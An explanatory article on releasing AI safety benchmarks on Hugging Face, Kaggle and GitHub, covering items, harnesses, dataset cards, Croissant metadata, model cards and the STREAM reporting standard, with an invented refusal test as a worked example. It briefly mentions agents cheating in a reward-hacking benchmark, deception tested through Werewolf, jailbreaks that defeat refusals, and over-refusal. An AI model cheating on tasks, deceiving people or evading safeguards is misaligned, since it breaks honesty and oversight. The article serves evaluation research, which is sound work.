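# Publishing AI safety benchmarks on Kaggle and Hugging Face: documentation, reproducibility and misuse risk

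## What a safety benchmark release contains and where it is published

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions, requests or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to measure dangerous behaviour, dangerous ability or the strength of safeguards in an AI system. A program sends the items to a model, collects and grades the answers, and summarises the grades in a few numbers, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, customers use them to compare models, and outside researchers use them to check developers' claims.

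How far anyone can trust or reuse a benchmark score depends on the release, which is everything the makers publish with the benchmark: the test items, scoring code, documentation, results and usually a paper. Most releases are on one or more of Hugging Face, Kaggle and GitHub. Open publication lets other people rerun the test and find its mistakes. It can also give useful material to people who want to misuse AI, and it lets the items leak into the training data of later models, which may then score well only because they were trained on the test.

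AI safety benchmarking was slow to develop common standards. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford (2024) criticized developers for each reporting their own narrow choice of safety benchmarks. They cited a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. The Stanford group therefore ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, which covered six risk categories, from violence to deception. Standing public scoreboards have since appeared, including Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which holds 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, all written by the company's own researchers.

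### Three kinds of safety benchmark

A refusal test measures how well a model's safeguards hold by sending it requests it should refuse. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, introduced a recent example called the Safety Index. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which applies common adversarial techniques to see whether refusals survive. Many of these techniques are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Because a model that refused everything would score highest on a simple count of refusals, Artificial Analysis also sends harmless requests of the same type and takes a weighted mean of the two success rates, with more weight on refusals.

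Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes FORTRESS, a benchmark the company built for national-security and public-safety risks. It uses 500 dangerous prompts to calculate an adversarial risk score and 500 harmless but similar prompts to calculate a separate over-refusal score. Lower is better on both. Extra training cut the risk score of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 25.8 to 15.3 with the model's reasoning mode on, while the over-refusal score rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. A single combined score could have hidden the increase in over-refusal.

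Tests of hazardous knowledge or ability measure whether the model could help a wrongdoer at all. An item might be an exam question about a dangerous laboratory procedure, or a piece of vulnerable software that the model has to break into. Testers want to estimate uplift, which is how much the model helps a person towards causing harm beyond what they could already find or do. A refusal counts as a success in a refusal test, but here testers learn nothing from it about what the model knows. They also need something to grade against, so the release may include the correct answers or, for a hacking task, a working attack.

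Behaviour tests examine what a model does while pursuing a goal. Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark gives AI agents, systems that act through software tools, ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Games can serve the same purpose. Kang and Aaron (2026) explain in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* that Kaggle has models play Werewolf, a party game in which some players must lie about who they are, to see which is best at deception. Most items in a behaviour test are scenarios like these, with a goal, some files, a few tools and perhaps other players.

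Which file in a release is dangerous depends on the type of benchmark. A reader learns very little from a bare harmful request, because it leaves out the information the asker wants. The reader may learn more from the jailbreak around it, and from the models' answers if the authors publish them. In a knowledge test, the answer key can be hazardous even without any model's answers. Scenarios are less useful to a wrongdoer, and their owners tend to worry instead about contamination, which is a model's exposure to the items in training or through search during the test.

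Real benchmarks mix different kinds of test. Scale AI built a test of AI profiling, in which a model scores or sorts people by traits it has guessed, such as religion. One part tests refusal with 260 requests to profile people, each paired with a lawful version of the same task that leaves out the profiling. A final part tests behaviour. The testers change the name, a stated trait or the school on an otherwise identical record and check whether the model's decision changes. Authors therefore do better to classify each file in their release separately than to rely on the benchmark's label.

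### The parts of a release

Suppose a university group builds a hypothetical refusal test of 500 harmful requests, 100 in each of five risk areas. A program sends each request to a model once. Another AI model, the judge model, uses a written rule to mark each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The score is the percentage of refusals, so a model that refuses 430 requests scores 86%, and one changed verdict moves the score by 0.2 percentage points. Unlike FORTRESS, this test has no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

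A complete release of this benchmark would have the following parts.

| Part | In the invented benchmark | What a user cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The 500 requests, each with its risk area | Run the test on another model, or see what the authors counted as harmful |
| Reference answers or rubrics | The written rule for what counts as a refusal | Grade a borderline answer, such as half an answer with a warning, as the authors did |
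| Scoring code | The program that turns 500 verdicts into a percentage | Find out whether an empty answer or a crashed request counted as a refusal |
| Judge model | The grading model, with its exact version and instructions | Get the same verdicts on the same answers |
| Harness | The software that sends the items to a model and collects the answers, with its settings | Test a second model under the same conditions |
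| Model outputs | The text of all 500 answers from each model | Look for grading errors, or regrade the answers without paying for a new run |
| Result records | A structured file for each score, with the exact conditions behind it | Tell which model, settings and items produced the 86% |
| Cards | A dataset card for the requests and a model card for each model that the authors release | Judge whether the material suits a purpose, and whether its terms allow that use |
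| Report | The paper or article on the design | Learn why the authors chose these requests and what they think the score means |

Leaving the harness out of a release does more damage than a newcomer would expect. Kang and Aaron describe a benchmark that Kaggle published with an AI laboratory. A competing laboratory disliked its own result, ran the benchmark itself and published a much better one. It had used compaction, a feature of its API that condenses a long exchange, while Kaggle had not used compaction for any of the models. Nobody could have worked out this difference from the items and the two scores.

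Changing a single setting can greatly change a model's benchmark score, so a score means little unless the setting is reported with it. Before the extra training, Scale AI measured Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's FORTRESS risk score at 25.8 with reasoning mode on and 56.4 with it off.

A release should also record how each model was accessed. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers. The company sensibly wants to imitate what a motivated wrongdoer would face, but a proprietary model's refusal may then come from a filter around the model, so the index does not rank the models alone.

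Published results sometimes omit even the names of the models tested. Kaiyom and colleagues criticised the UK AI Safety Institute for reporting results on five language models without naming them. Outsiders could not check those results or act on them.

Authors often cannot publish the judge model. If it is a commercial system, they can give its exact version and instructions, but the model stays on its owner's servers, and the owner may retire it. Publishing the model outputs is then more useful, because another team can at least grade the same 500 answers with a different judge and see how many verdicts change.

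Other gaps are deliberate. Gray Swan publishes each benchmark's method and every model's results but keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. Readers can compare how well the safeguards of 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons, but they cannot run the test on other models or check the quality of the items.

### How the hosts work

Kang and Aaron estimate that ten or more AI benchmarks come out every day, and the leaderboards in the papers become outdated once the authors move on. A shared host gives the files a lasting address and a format that other people's software can read, but it does not keep the leaderboards up to date.

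The Hugging Face Hub stores material in repositories, which Hugging Face describes as version-controlled folders built on Git, software that records successive versions of files. Each saved change, or commit, has its own identifier, so anyone can go back to the exact version, or revision, that a paper used if the paper names it. A repository holds a model, a dataset or a Space, which is a small app that runs in the browser. A dataset's page has a viewer for browsing the data before downloading them and a dataset card, where the authors explain what the data are, where they came from and how others may use them. A programmer can load the dataset with a single line of code. Owners can keep a dataset private or gate it so that users must request access.

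The Hub also offers Storage Buckets, which a benchmark author could easily choose by mistake. They are meant for training checkpoints, logs and other bulky files that need no version control, and they keep no file history. If the group stored the invented benchmark's 500 requests in a bucket and later replaced ten of them, users would have no way to see what had changed. In a dataset repository, the change would appear as a commit, with the old and new text side by side.

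GitHub also runs on Git, but programmers use it mainly for software. The harness and scoring code normally go there, along with installation instructions, bug reports and discussion of proposed fixes. If a benchmark's data is on Hugging Face and its code is on GitHub, the two have separate version histories, and reproducing a result requires the right revision of each.

Kaggle is a Google-owned platform known for data-science competitions, with more than 30 million users by its staff's count. It offers benchmark authors three formats. A Kaggle dataset is a page with a description and downloadable files, much like a dataset on Hugging Face. A notebook combines text with code that runs on Kaggle's machines, so readers can repeat an analysis in the browser without installing anything. In a Kaggle benchmark, a selection of models is tested on a set of questions and ranked by the results. Kaggle's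 own Game Arena, where models play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, uses two of these formats. Kang and Aaron explain that the models' conversations go into a public dataset and their ratings appear as a benchmark.

### Kaggle Community Benchmarks

Kaggle Benchmarks began in 2025 as a showcase for tests from established research groups, such as Meta's MultiLoKo and Google's FACTS. On 14 January 2026, Kaggle opened the format to everyone. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) describes the procedure. A user first creates tasks, each of which tests a model on one specific problem and can involve images, multi-turn conversation, code execution or tool use. The user then groups the tasks into a benchmark and selects models, and Kaggle runs the tasks on those models and generates a leaderboard.

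Within a task, the author writes assertions that check the model's answer. In an example from Kang and Aaron, the model is asked what gets wetter as it dries, and the assertion is that the answer contains the word "towel". When matching words isn't enough to check an answer, the author can use a judge model. In a larger example, models had to recreate a drawing from a web comic as vector graphics, with separate assertions for whether the model produced a valid image and whether the image had the correct text.

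A Kaggle "task" is therefore not quite the same as an item. The invented benchmark could have five tasks, one for each risk area, each with 100 requests and a judge's verdict on every answer. The leaderboard could then show the risk areas where a model's refusals fail, as well as its total score.

Kaggle is attractive to authors without a budget because it gives free access, within a quota, to models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other developers, where an author would otherwise have to pay each company separately. It also records the exact outputs and interactions so that others can audit a result, as Aaron and Risdal stress. Recording has no downside for a riddle about towels, but in a refusal test every failed refusal leaves a harmful answer in the log. A model that scores 86% on the invented benchmark has complied 70 times, and the group should find out who can read those 70 answers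 before it starts the first run.

Benchmark authors at first had to write their tasks in Kaggle's web-based notebook editor, but since 4 June 2026 they can work on their own computers. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless*, describe commands for creating, validating, pushing, running and downloading tasks from a local command line. They also supply a "skill", written instructions that teach an AI coding agent to build a task from a plain-language description. Working with local files also helps with documentation, because the author can keep the source of every task in a GitHub repository and push the same files to Kaggle.

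By June users had created more than 10,000 tasks. That figure shows how easy tasks have become to create, but it isn't evidence of their quality. Kang and Aaron concede that a good evaluation takes a lot of work. Their best case for open participation is a benchmark by an engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience in wastewater treatment. He told them about severe incidents in his country in which people had not followed safety protocols and some had died. He based the benchmark on his own experience and used material that existed nowhere else on the web. An AI laboratory was unlikely to write that benchmark, and few people outside the trade could check its answer key.

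### Model Risk Bench, a release across several hosts

A large release is seldom published on only one site. NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026 at its GTC conference in Washington, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the suite is available on GitHub. NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that the Linux Foundation now oversees. The suite combines shared definitions of risk, evaluations, and post-training (further training that changes how a finished model behaves). It is broader than a safety benchmark in the strict sense because it includes remedies as well as tests.

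The definitions come from a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Scovetta (2026) announced for Microsoft on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the paper sorts risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias, and then into 30 narrower types. It focuses on companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, without a provider's filter. Someone may also have altered a model's files before the company received them. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before testing anything, because behavioural tests cannot establish which model is on the machine. A benchmark score for an open-weight model is likewise reliable only if the tested file has been correctly identified.

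The parts of Model Risk Bench are published in several places. The October paper has a GitHub repository, and NVIDIA presents the risk categories on its research website. The Nemotron models that Scale AI tested are on Hugging Face, a project partner that NVIDIA is in the process of buying. Scale AI publishes its results and the FORTRESS leaderboard on its own site. The project also includes contributions other than tests. According to *助力 AI 管控*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Cisco supplied models and tools for purposes such as code security and tracing a model's origin, while Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on a monitor that reads a model's internal activations for signs of harmful intent.

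The leaderboard for the risk categories, the Safety Index, is on Artificial Analysis' site, but a high rank gives a buyer no information about three of the five categories. The launch version covers only offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context.

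Some of the remaining risks had no public test, so Scale AI built new ones, including the profiling test, according to *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). After post-training, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 59% of the profiling requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful twins. With these figures and an account of how the test works, the article provides the report and the results listed in the table above. To run the test on a different model, another team would need the 260 requests, their twins, the grading rule and the harness, which a company's article cannot replace.

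The release date of Model Risk Bench depends on which part of the release is meant. Scale AI dates its publication to October, alongside the guidance paper, while Infosecurity Magazine dates the launch to 1 December. Anyone who cites a result from the suite should give the repository and revision, because the name and month do not identify which files were used.

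## Dataset cards: describing the test

A person who downloads the invented benchmark's 500 requests gets a column of text. To use it, they need to know why the group counted each request as harmful, who checked that judgement, and what a refusal rate of 86% means. The authors explain this in the dataset card. The usual card formats suit ordinary training data, so a safety benchmark's card needs a good deal more information.

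### From datasheets to benchmark cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that the makers of every dataset publish a document on how and why they built it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists its topics as motivation, composition, collection process, recommended uses, distribution and maintenance. In 2022 Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google introduced Data Cards, structured summaries of the facts that different readers need about a dataset.

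Both formats describe data, but a benchmark also has a scoring rule. A complete datasheet for the 500 requests could still omit whether an empty answer counts as a refusal. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a card for the whole test, defined as a dataset together with its metrics and processing steps. The template keeps the datasheet topics, such as the source of the data and the method of annotation. It adds fields for how to calculate the score, how to interpret a high or low value, what earlier models scored and how the test's developers validated it. Others cover the risks that the benchmark targets, the harm that could follow if a model does badly, and similar benchmarks.

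Sokol and colleagues tried the template on two groups, using 100 draft cards that GPT-4o mini had written from benchmark papers. They interviewed ten benchmark users for 30 to 45 minutes each: six PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical-sales engineer. Each described how they choose a benchmark, then read an example card. A strong majority said such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. More than half asked for sample data and direct comparisons with similar tests. Including sample data in a safety benchmark's card needs some thought, because on Hugging Face the card stays public even when the files are gated.

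The researchers also emailed benchmark authors and asked them to check draft cards for their benchmarks. Of the 25 who replied, ten said that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. The other 15 drafts apparently needed more than that, though Sokol and colleagues treat the replies as broad confirmation. Authors corrected dataset sizes and descriptions of methods, and some objected that the listed risks did not apply. The studies had no comparison group, so nobody yet knows whether people with a card choose better benchmarks than people without one.

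### The card on Hugging Face and Kaggle

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, a page of the Hub's documentation, the card is simply the README.md file in the dataset's repository, which the Hub displays on the dataset's main page. It has a header for machines and prose for people. The header sits between two lines of three dashes and uses YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. The invented benchmark might have this one:

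```yaml
---
pretty_name: Refusal-500
language:
- en
license: other
license_details: "Safety testing and research only"
task_categories:
- text-generation
configs:
- config_name: weapons
  data_files: weapons.csv
- config_name: illegal_goods
  data_files: illegal_goods.csv
extra_gated_prompt: "I will not train a model to comply with these requests."
---
```

People can filter datasets on the Hub by the language, licence and task fields. The configurations are named subsets that users can load separately, and the group would add three more for its other risk areas. The last field holds the terms that users must accept before downloading a gated dataset. An older Hugging Face list of header fields also includes one for questions to people requesting access.

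The CC BY 4.0 licence, which many authors choose out of habit, lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose if they give credit. A list of prohibited uses in a safety dataset's card would contradict that licence, so the example card lists its licence as "other" and sets its own terms.

For the prose below the header, the Hugging Face community recommends a template with five sections: a description of the dataset, its structure, its creation, considerations for using it, and additional information such as citations. The considerations section covers social impact, biases and limitations, and much of what is specific to a safety benchmark belongs there.

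Kaggle authors enter similar information in a JSON file. The example in Kaggle's *Dataset Metadata* has fields for a title, subtitle, description, identifier, licence and keywords, followed by an entry for each file. A file's entry can include a description and a schema that gives the name, meaning and data type of every column. The schema lets benchmark users see which column holds the request and which holds the risk area. All information about harm, threats and reviewers has to go into the general description.

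### Croissant

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, developed the Croissant format so that search engines and software can read dataset descriptions from any host. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support it, so an author who publishes on both Hugging Face and Kaggle does not have to describe the same files twice in different formats. The *Croissant Format Specification* has separate layers for facts about the whole dataset, such as its name and licence, for the files, and for the structure of the records inside them. Croissant files use JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which each name refers to a shared vocabulary.

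The responsible-AI extension adds fields whose names begin with "rai:". MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* traces several of them to the hosts' own documentation, with the fields for social impact, bias and limitations coming from Hugging Face and the field for data collection from Kaggle. This shortened fragment describes the invented benchmark and leaves out the layer that lists the files:

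```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "Refusal-500",
  "inLanguage": "en",
  "rai:dataAnnotationProtocol": "Two reviewers label each request independently",
  "rai:dataLimitations": "No harmless requests, so no measure of over-refusal",
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "name": "illegal_goods",
    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "name": "request",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
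      "source": {
        "fileObject": {"@id": "illegal_goods.csv"},
        "extract": {"column": "request"}
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

A program uses the last lines to find the text of each request in the "request" column of one file. A host can infer that part from the data, but not the annotation protocol or the limitations, so authors have to supply those. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, now requires responsible-AI fields with dataset submissions.

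Version 1.1 of Croissant added machine-readable provenance and usage policies, according to the Open Data Institute. Croissant still describes datasets much better than it describes tests. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 descriptive fields in this version, ten general and twenty for responsible AI. None is for a scoring rule, a threat model or the policy used to assign labels.

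### What a safety benchmark's card needs

A request labelled "harmful" breaks some rule, and readers need to know that rule. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that they often use the same familiar metric names for different measurements. One benchmark's "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, while another's is a weighted grade of medical safety. Solanke recommends that authors publish an exact definition of each metric, including the type of judge and how results are aggregated. For a refusal test, the group should also publish its harm policy and label each request with the number of the clause it breaks.

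The threat model describes what the assumed attacker knows, what access they have and how hard they try. If a test uses only direct requests and sends each one once, a buyer can infer little from the score about how the model would handle someone who spends a week on jailbreaks.

Authors should name or describe the people who wrote the items and those who reviewed them, and report how often the reviewers agreed. A raw percentage is misleading when most items have the same label. Suppose that two reviewers label 700 candidate requests for the invented benchmark. They agree that 520 are harmful and 110 are acceptable, and they split on the other 70, with each reviewer being the stricter one half of the time. That is 90% agreement. But each reviewer called 555 of the 700 harmful, or 79.3%, and two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 67.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa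 corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.900 − 0.672) / (1 − 0.672) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

One kappa for the whole collection can still hide low agreement in one part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, which covers four countries and has exemplary documentation for the collection as a whole, but had a kappa of 0.13 in its Kenyan part. The same could happen with the 700 requests. If the reviewers agreed on only 108 of the 140 about illegal goods, and each called 116 of them harmful, kappa would be 0.20 for that area and 0.80 for the other four combined. The group should therefore publish kappa for each risk area.

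The welfare of the people who review this material matters too. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya through a workers' collective. Of these, 89 had been exposed to graphic content, 60 of them daily, and the survey found no consistent link between exposure and pay. The respondents did all kinds of data work, so the figures aren't specific to benchmark reviewers, but they are reason enough for a dataset card to record reviewers' pay, limits on their exposure and their right to skip an item.

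A card should also state whether the benchmark has harmless counterparts to its harmful requests, as FORTRESS does. Solanke describes a stricter design in NESSiE, which scores tasks in pairs. A model passes a pair only if it withholds the forbidden information in one task and provides the permitted information in the other, so a model that always refuses fails every pair.

The remaining entries are short, but ordinary datasets usually omit them. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined the pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. The study first appeared at a conference in 2023, so its data are old. Only two pages gave uses to avoid, and none had a list of errors. Thirty gave a contact for the owner, including 20 on Kaggle and five on Hugging Face. If a safety benchmark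 gives no contact, people who find a hazardous item can only report it in public.

### An example card

With the numbers above, the group could write this card for its refusal test. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Refusal-500 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measures how often a chat model refuses 500 harmful requests in English, 100 in each of five areas: weapons, hacking, fraud, harassment and illegal goods |
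| Harm policy | Version 1.2, in the repository. Each request has the number of the clause it breaks. "Illegal" means illegal in England on 1 March 2026. The labels of 25 requests depend on that choice, and a column marks them |
| Threat model | A person without special skills who asks directly, once, in an ordinary chat. No jailbreaks, follow-up questions or changes to the model |
| Writers and reviewers | Four researchers wrote 700 candidates. Two outside reviewers labelled each one independently. The final 500 come from the 520 that both called harmful |
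| Agreement | κ = 0.70 overall, 0.80 for the first four areas together and 0.20 for illegal goods, where the draft policy did not name a country |
| Reviewer welfare | Hourly pay, at most two hours of reading a day, and the right to skip any request. Reviewers saw no model answers |
| Scoring | A judge model marks each answer as refusal or compliance. The score is the percentage of refusals. The harness sends a request again after an empty answer |
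| Over-refusal | Not measured. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so users should add a test with harmless requests |
| Known errors | Requests 118 and 431 are near-duplicates. In a hand check of 200 answers, the judge model got six wrong |
| What a high score does not show | That the model lacks dangerous knowledge, resists jailbreaks, refuses in other languages or acts safely when it has tools |
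| Prohibited uses | Training a model to comply with the requests; presenting the score as proof that a product is safe |
| Contact | A shared mailbox for corrections, and a private one for reports of misuse |

The card shows a weak kappa of 0.20 for illegal goods, so a reader might decide to drop that area. If the card had shown only the overall kappa of 0.70, the same reader would have trusted all 500 labels equally. The group should also add a line about its canary string, a unique marker that helps developers keep the files out of training data.

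### A request that is legal in one country and a crime in another

One of the 25 marked requests asks for advice on growing cannabis at home, which is a crime in England. Canadian federal law allows adults to grow up to four plants per household. Suppose all 25 requests are lawful in Canada, and a model helps with them but refuses the other 475. It scores 95% on the full test. If a Canadian company uses the column to remove the 25 requests, the model scores 100% without any change in its answers. A second model that refuses all 500 scores 100% either way, although 25 of the requests it refused are lawful in Canada.

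The card partly handles this case, because a Canadian reader can see whose law the labels follow and recalculate the score. But the request doesn't state the user's location, so a model that answers "this depends on where you live" and then explains the Canadian rules has behaved sensibly. The judge model may still mark that answer as compliance. To test the behaviour properly, the group would have to send each of the 25 requests twice, once stating that the user is in England and once that the user is in Canada, and label the two versions differently.

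Company policies can cause the same problem within a single country. A tutoring service for schoolchildren in Canada may want its model to refuse all advice on growing cannabis, while a licensed grower there would find such a model useless. With clause numbers, each can select the requests that its own rules cover. The group would do best to publish one score for the 475 requests that don't depend on local law and a separate score for the other 25 under each policy it has tested. It would also have to keep the policy's date current, since a new law can immediately make a correct label wrong.

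### How completely authors fill in cards

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) is the largest study of dataset cards, but its data is already old. It covers all 24,065 dataset repositories that were on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 7,433 of them (30.9%) had a non-empty card, though these received 95.0% of the downloads. Among datasets with a card, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

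Even in the top 100 cards, the description and structure of the data took up about 70% of the text, while the considerations for use took up 2.1%. A safety benchmark card with these proportions would describe the columns at length and the benchmark's limits in a sentence or two.

More recent counts measure other things, so they can't show whether the sections have improved. Wilson and colleagues analysed the metadata of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets in December 2025 and found a declared language for 57,484, about one in ten. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 3,338 datasets that feed into models and apps, and found no README in 34.7% and no LICENSE file in 96.5%, although authors on Hugging Face usually declare the licence in the header instead.

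Papers fill some of the gaps. Arda and colleagues checked 602 dataset papers for the 30 Croissant fields and found an average of 19.2 per paper. Of the 102 papers that people checked by hand, 95% stated limitations, 67% analysed annotation quality, 43% described the annotators and 24% gave a licence. These figures cover only the papers, so some of the missing information may be on the datasets' own pages.

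Solanke's catalogue records the upkeep and languages of safety benchmarks, but not how complete their cards are. It classes 96 of its 195 benchmarks as having stale Hugging Face datasets, and 165 test only in English. A stale benchmark can still be sound, but its card is less likely to document errors that users found after publication.

### Box-ticking, and cards that programs write

Critics of cards can argue that authors will fill in the required fields without thinking any harder about their data, and there is some evidence for this. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Rao and colleagues, who found that only 14% of AI model cards mentioned risks and that 96% of those had identical text. An old version of Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card* told authors to write "[More Information Needed]" in any field they couldn't complete. Even in Sokol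 and colleagues' own paper, the sample card for BBQ, a test of social bias, has the entry "Ensured for publicly released data" under compliance with regulations, which gives readers nothing to check.

Cards also take time to write, and they go out of date. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), written by people who design such templates, acknowledges that a card can mislead users if it isn't updated along with the data, and that a documentation standard can be a heavy burden on inexperienced or underfunded researchers.

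Still, forms do change what people document. Rondina and colleagues found that every OpenML page in their sample gave the licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face, and that every Kaggle page had statistics on the data, compared with none on Hugging Face. They attribute such gaps to the sites' metadata forms. Forms work well for facts with a short, definite answer, but a compulsory box for an open question about social impact may well produce more of the copied text that Rao and colleagues found.

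Automatic drafting could reduce the work of documenting a benchmark. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that read a paper and fill in the Croissant fields. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. Four designs that used the same model but split the work into steps scored lower. Among the errors human reviewers found in a set of earlier machine drafts, 43.0% were incomplete answers and 9.7% were invented content. Such drafts are useful if the benchmark's developers check them for missing information.

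Hofmann and colleagues at IBM add a check of the card's claims against its sources. Their program gathers material from the benchmark's paper and repository, has a language model write the card, and then splits the card into single claims. For each claim, it retrieves relevant passages and scores how well they support it from 0 to 1. Claims with low scores go back to the model or to a person. The paper has no figures on how accurate the finished cards are. Hofmann and colleagues also note that the check can miss omissions. For example, if a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions in Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese would pass.

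Better models won't close every gap, because some facts aren't in the sources. For example, a program can't find out how long the reviewers read each day if nobody wrote it down. *MetaGAI* (2026), a test of automatic card writing, bases its reference cards on the paper, the GitHub repository and the Hugging Face page, because papers often leave out practical details. In the papers that Arda and colleagues checked by hand, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries had no answer in the text.

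Programs are more reliable at checking a card against the files. The group's card gives 500 requests, 25 marked labels, a clause number for each request and a kappa for illegal goods. A short script could count the rows and look up every clause in the policy. If the group releases the reviewers' original labels for all 700 candidates, the script could also recalculate kappa. Running it after every change to the repository could catch an outdated card. Someone who understands the test would still need to write the threat model and explain the limits of a high score.

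## Model cards and result records: describing the systems tested and their scores

The dataset card for Refusal-500, the invented benchmark, describes the 500 requests and the rule for grading the answers. A reader needs two more documents to learn about the model that scored 86%. A model card describes who made the model, its purpose, its training data and how well it works. A result record describes a single run, in which one version of that model, under particular settings, refused 430 of the 500 requests.

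One way to decide where a fact belongs is to ask what would make it out of date. If the group rewrites ten requests, it has to revise the dataset card, and a developer who retrains a model has to revise the model card. A result record describes a finished run, so it doesn't go out of date, and any new run needs its own record.

People confuse these documents partly because the older formats have no proper place to record test conditions. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, dataset documentation does not explain in one place how a particular model was tested. Benchmark documentation covers one benchmark at a time, but readers also want to see one model's results on many benchmarks. The standard model card has a section on ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests.

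### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page document, called a model card, with every trained model. They were responding to failures that an average score can hide. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

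A model card gives separate results for each relevant group, for conditions such as lighting or camera type, and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for confidence intervals, a description of the test data and a list of unsuitable uses. Their example card covers a smile detector. When it marked older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also tended to miss real smiles among men of all ages. A single accuracy figure could have hidden both problems.

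In a refusal test, the obvious way to group results is by risk area. Suppose Refusal-500 has 100 prompts in each of five areas, and the 430 refusals consist of 98 for weapons, 95 for hacking, 92 for harassment, 85 for illegal goods and 60 for fraud. A bank that wants a model for customer service should care more about the 60% refusal rate for fraud than about the overall 86%.

Unlike a smile detector, which does one job, a chatbot has thousands of uses, and its behaviour also depends on the developer's filters, standing instructions and tools. Developers of the most capable models now publish much longer reports, under names such as model card, system card and safety card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) observes that many of these reports look like scientific papers but leave out basic details of their methods.

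"System card" is the more accurate name when the developer has tested a whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a system card that lists the versions of both the model and its guardrails, the known hazards, and the measures against them. The software that builds the product would fill in most entries automatically. A developer can change a refusal score by updating a filter without changing the model, and a card that gives only the model's version would not show this.

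Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, a problem that longer documents don't solve. They recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

### STREAM, a standard for the safety chapters

STREAM is a checklist for how these reports describe benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

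Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer can't rely on readers to look up the benchmark's original paper. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it completely and earn full marks, but outsiders would then have the facts they need to criticise the test.

Several criteria on safeguards require the report to identify the model version tested, say whether customers get that version, list the active safeguards, and describe any attempts to get around them. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. They also warn that the version without safeguards doesn't always score higher. OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards in place.

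Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers omit those details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Under STREAM, the report should also include an example item from each test, with any dangerous words redacted. Even a redacted example shows whether the test calls for a fact or a long laboratory protocol.

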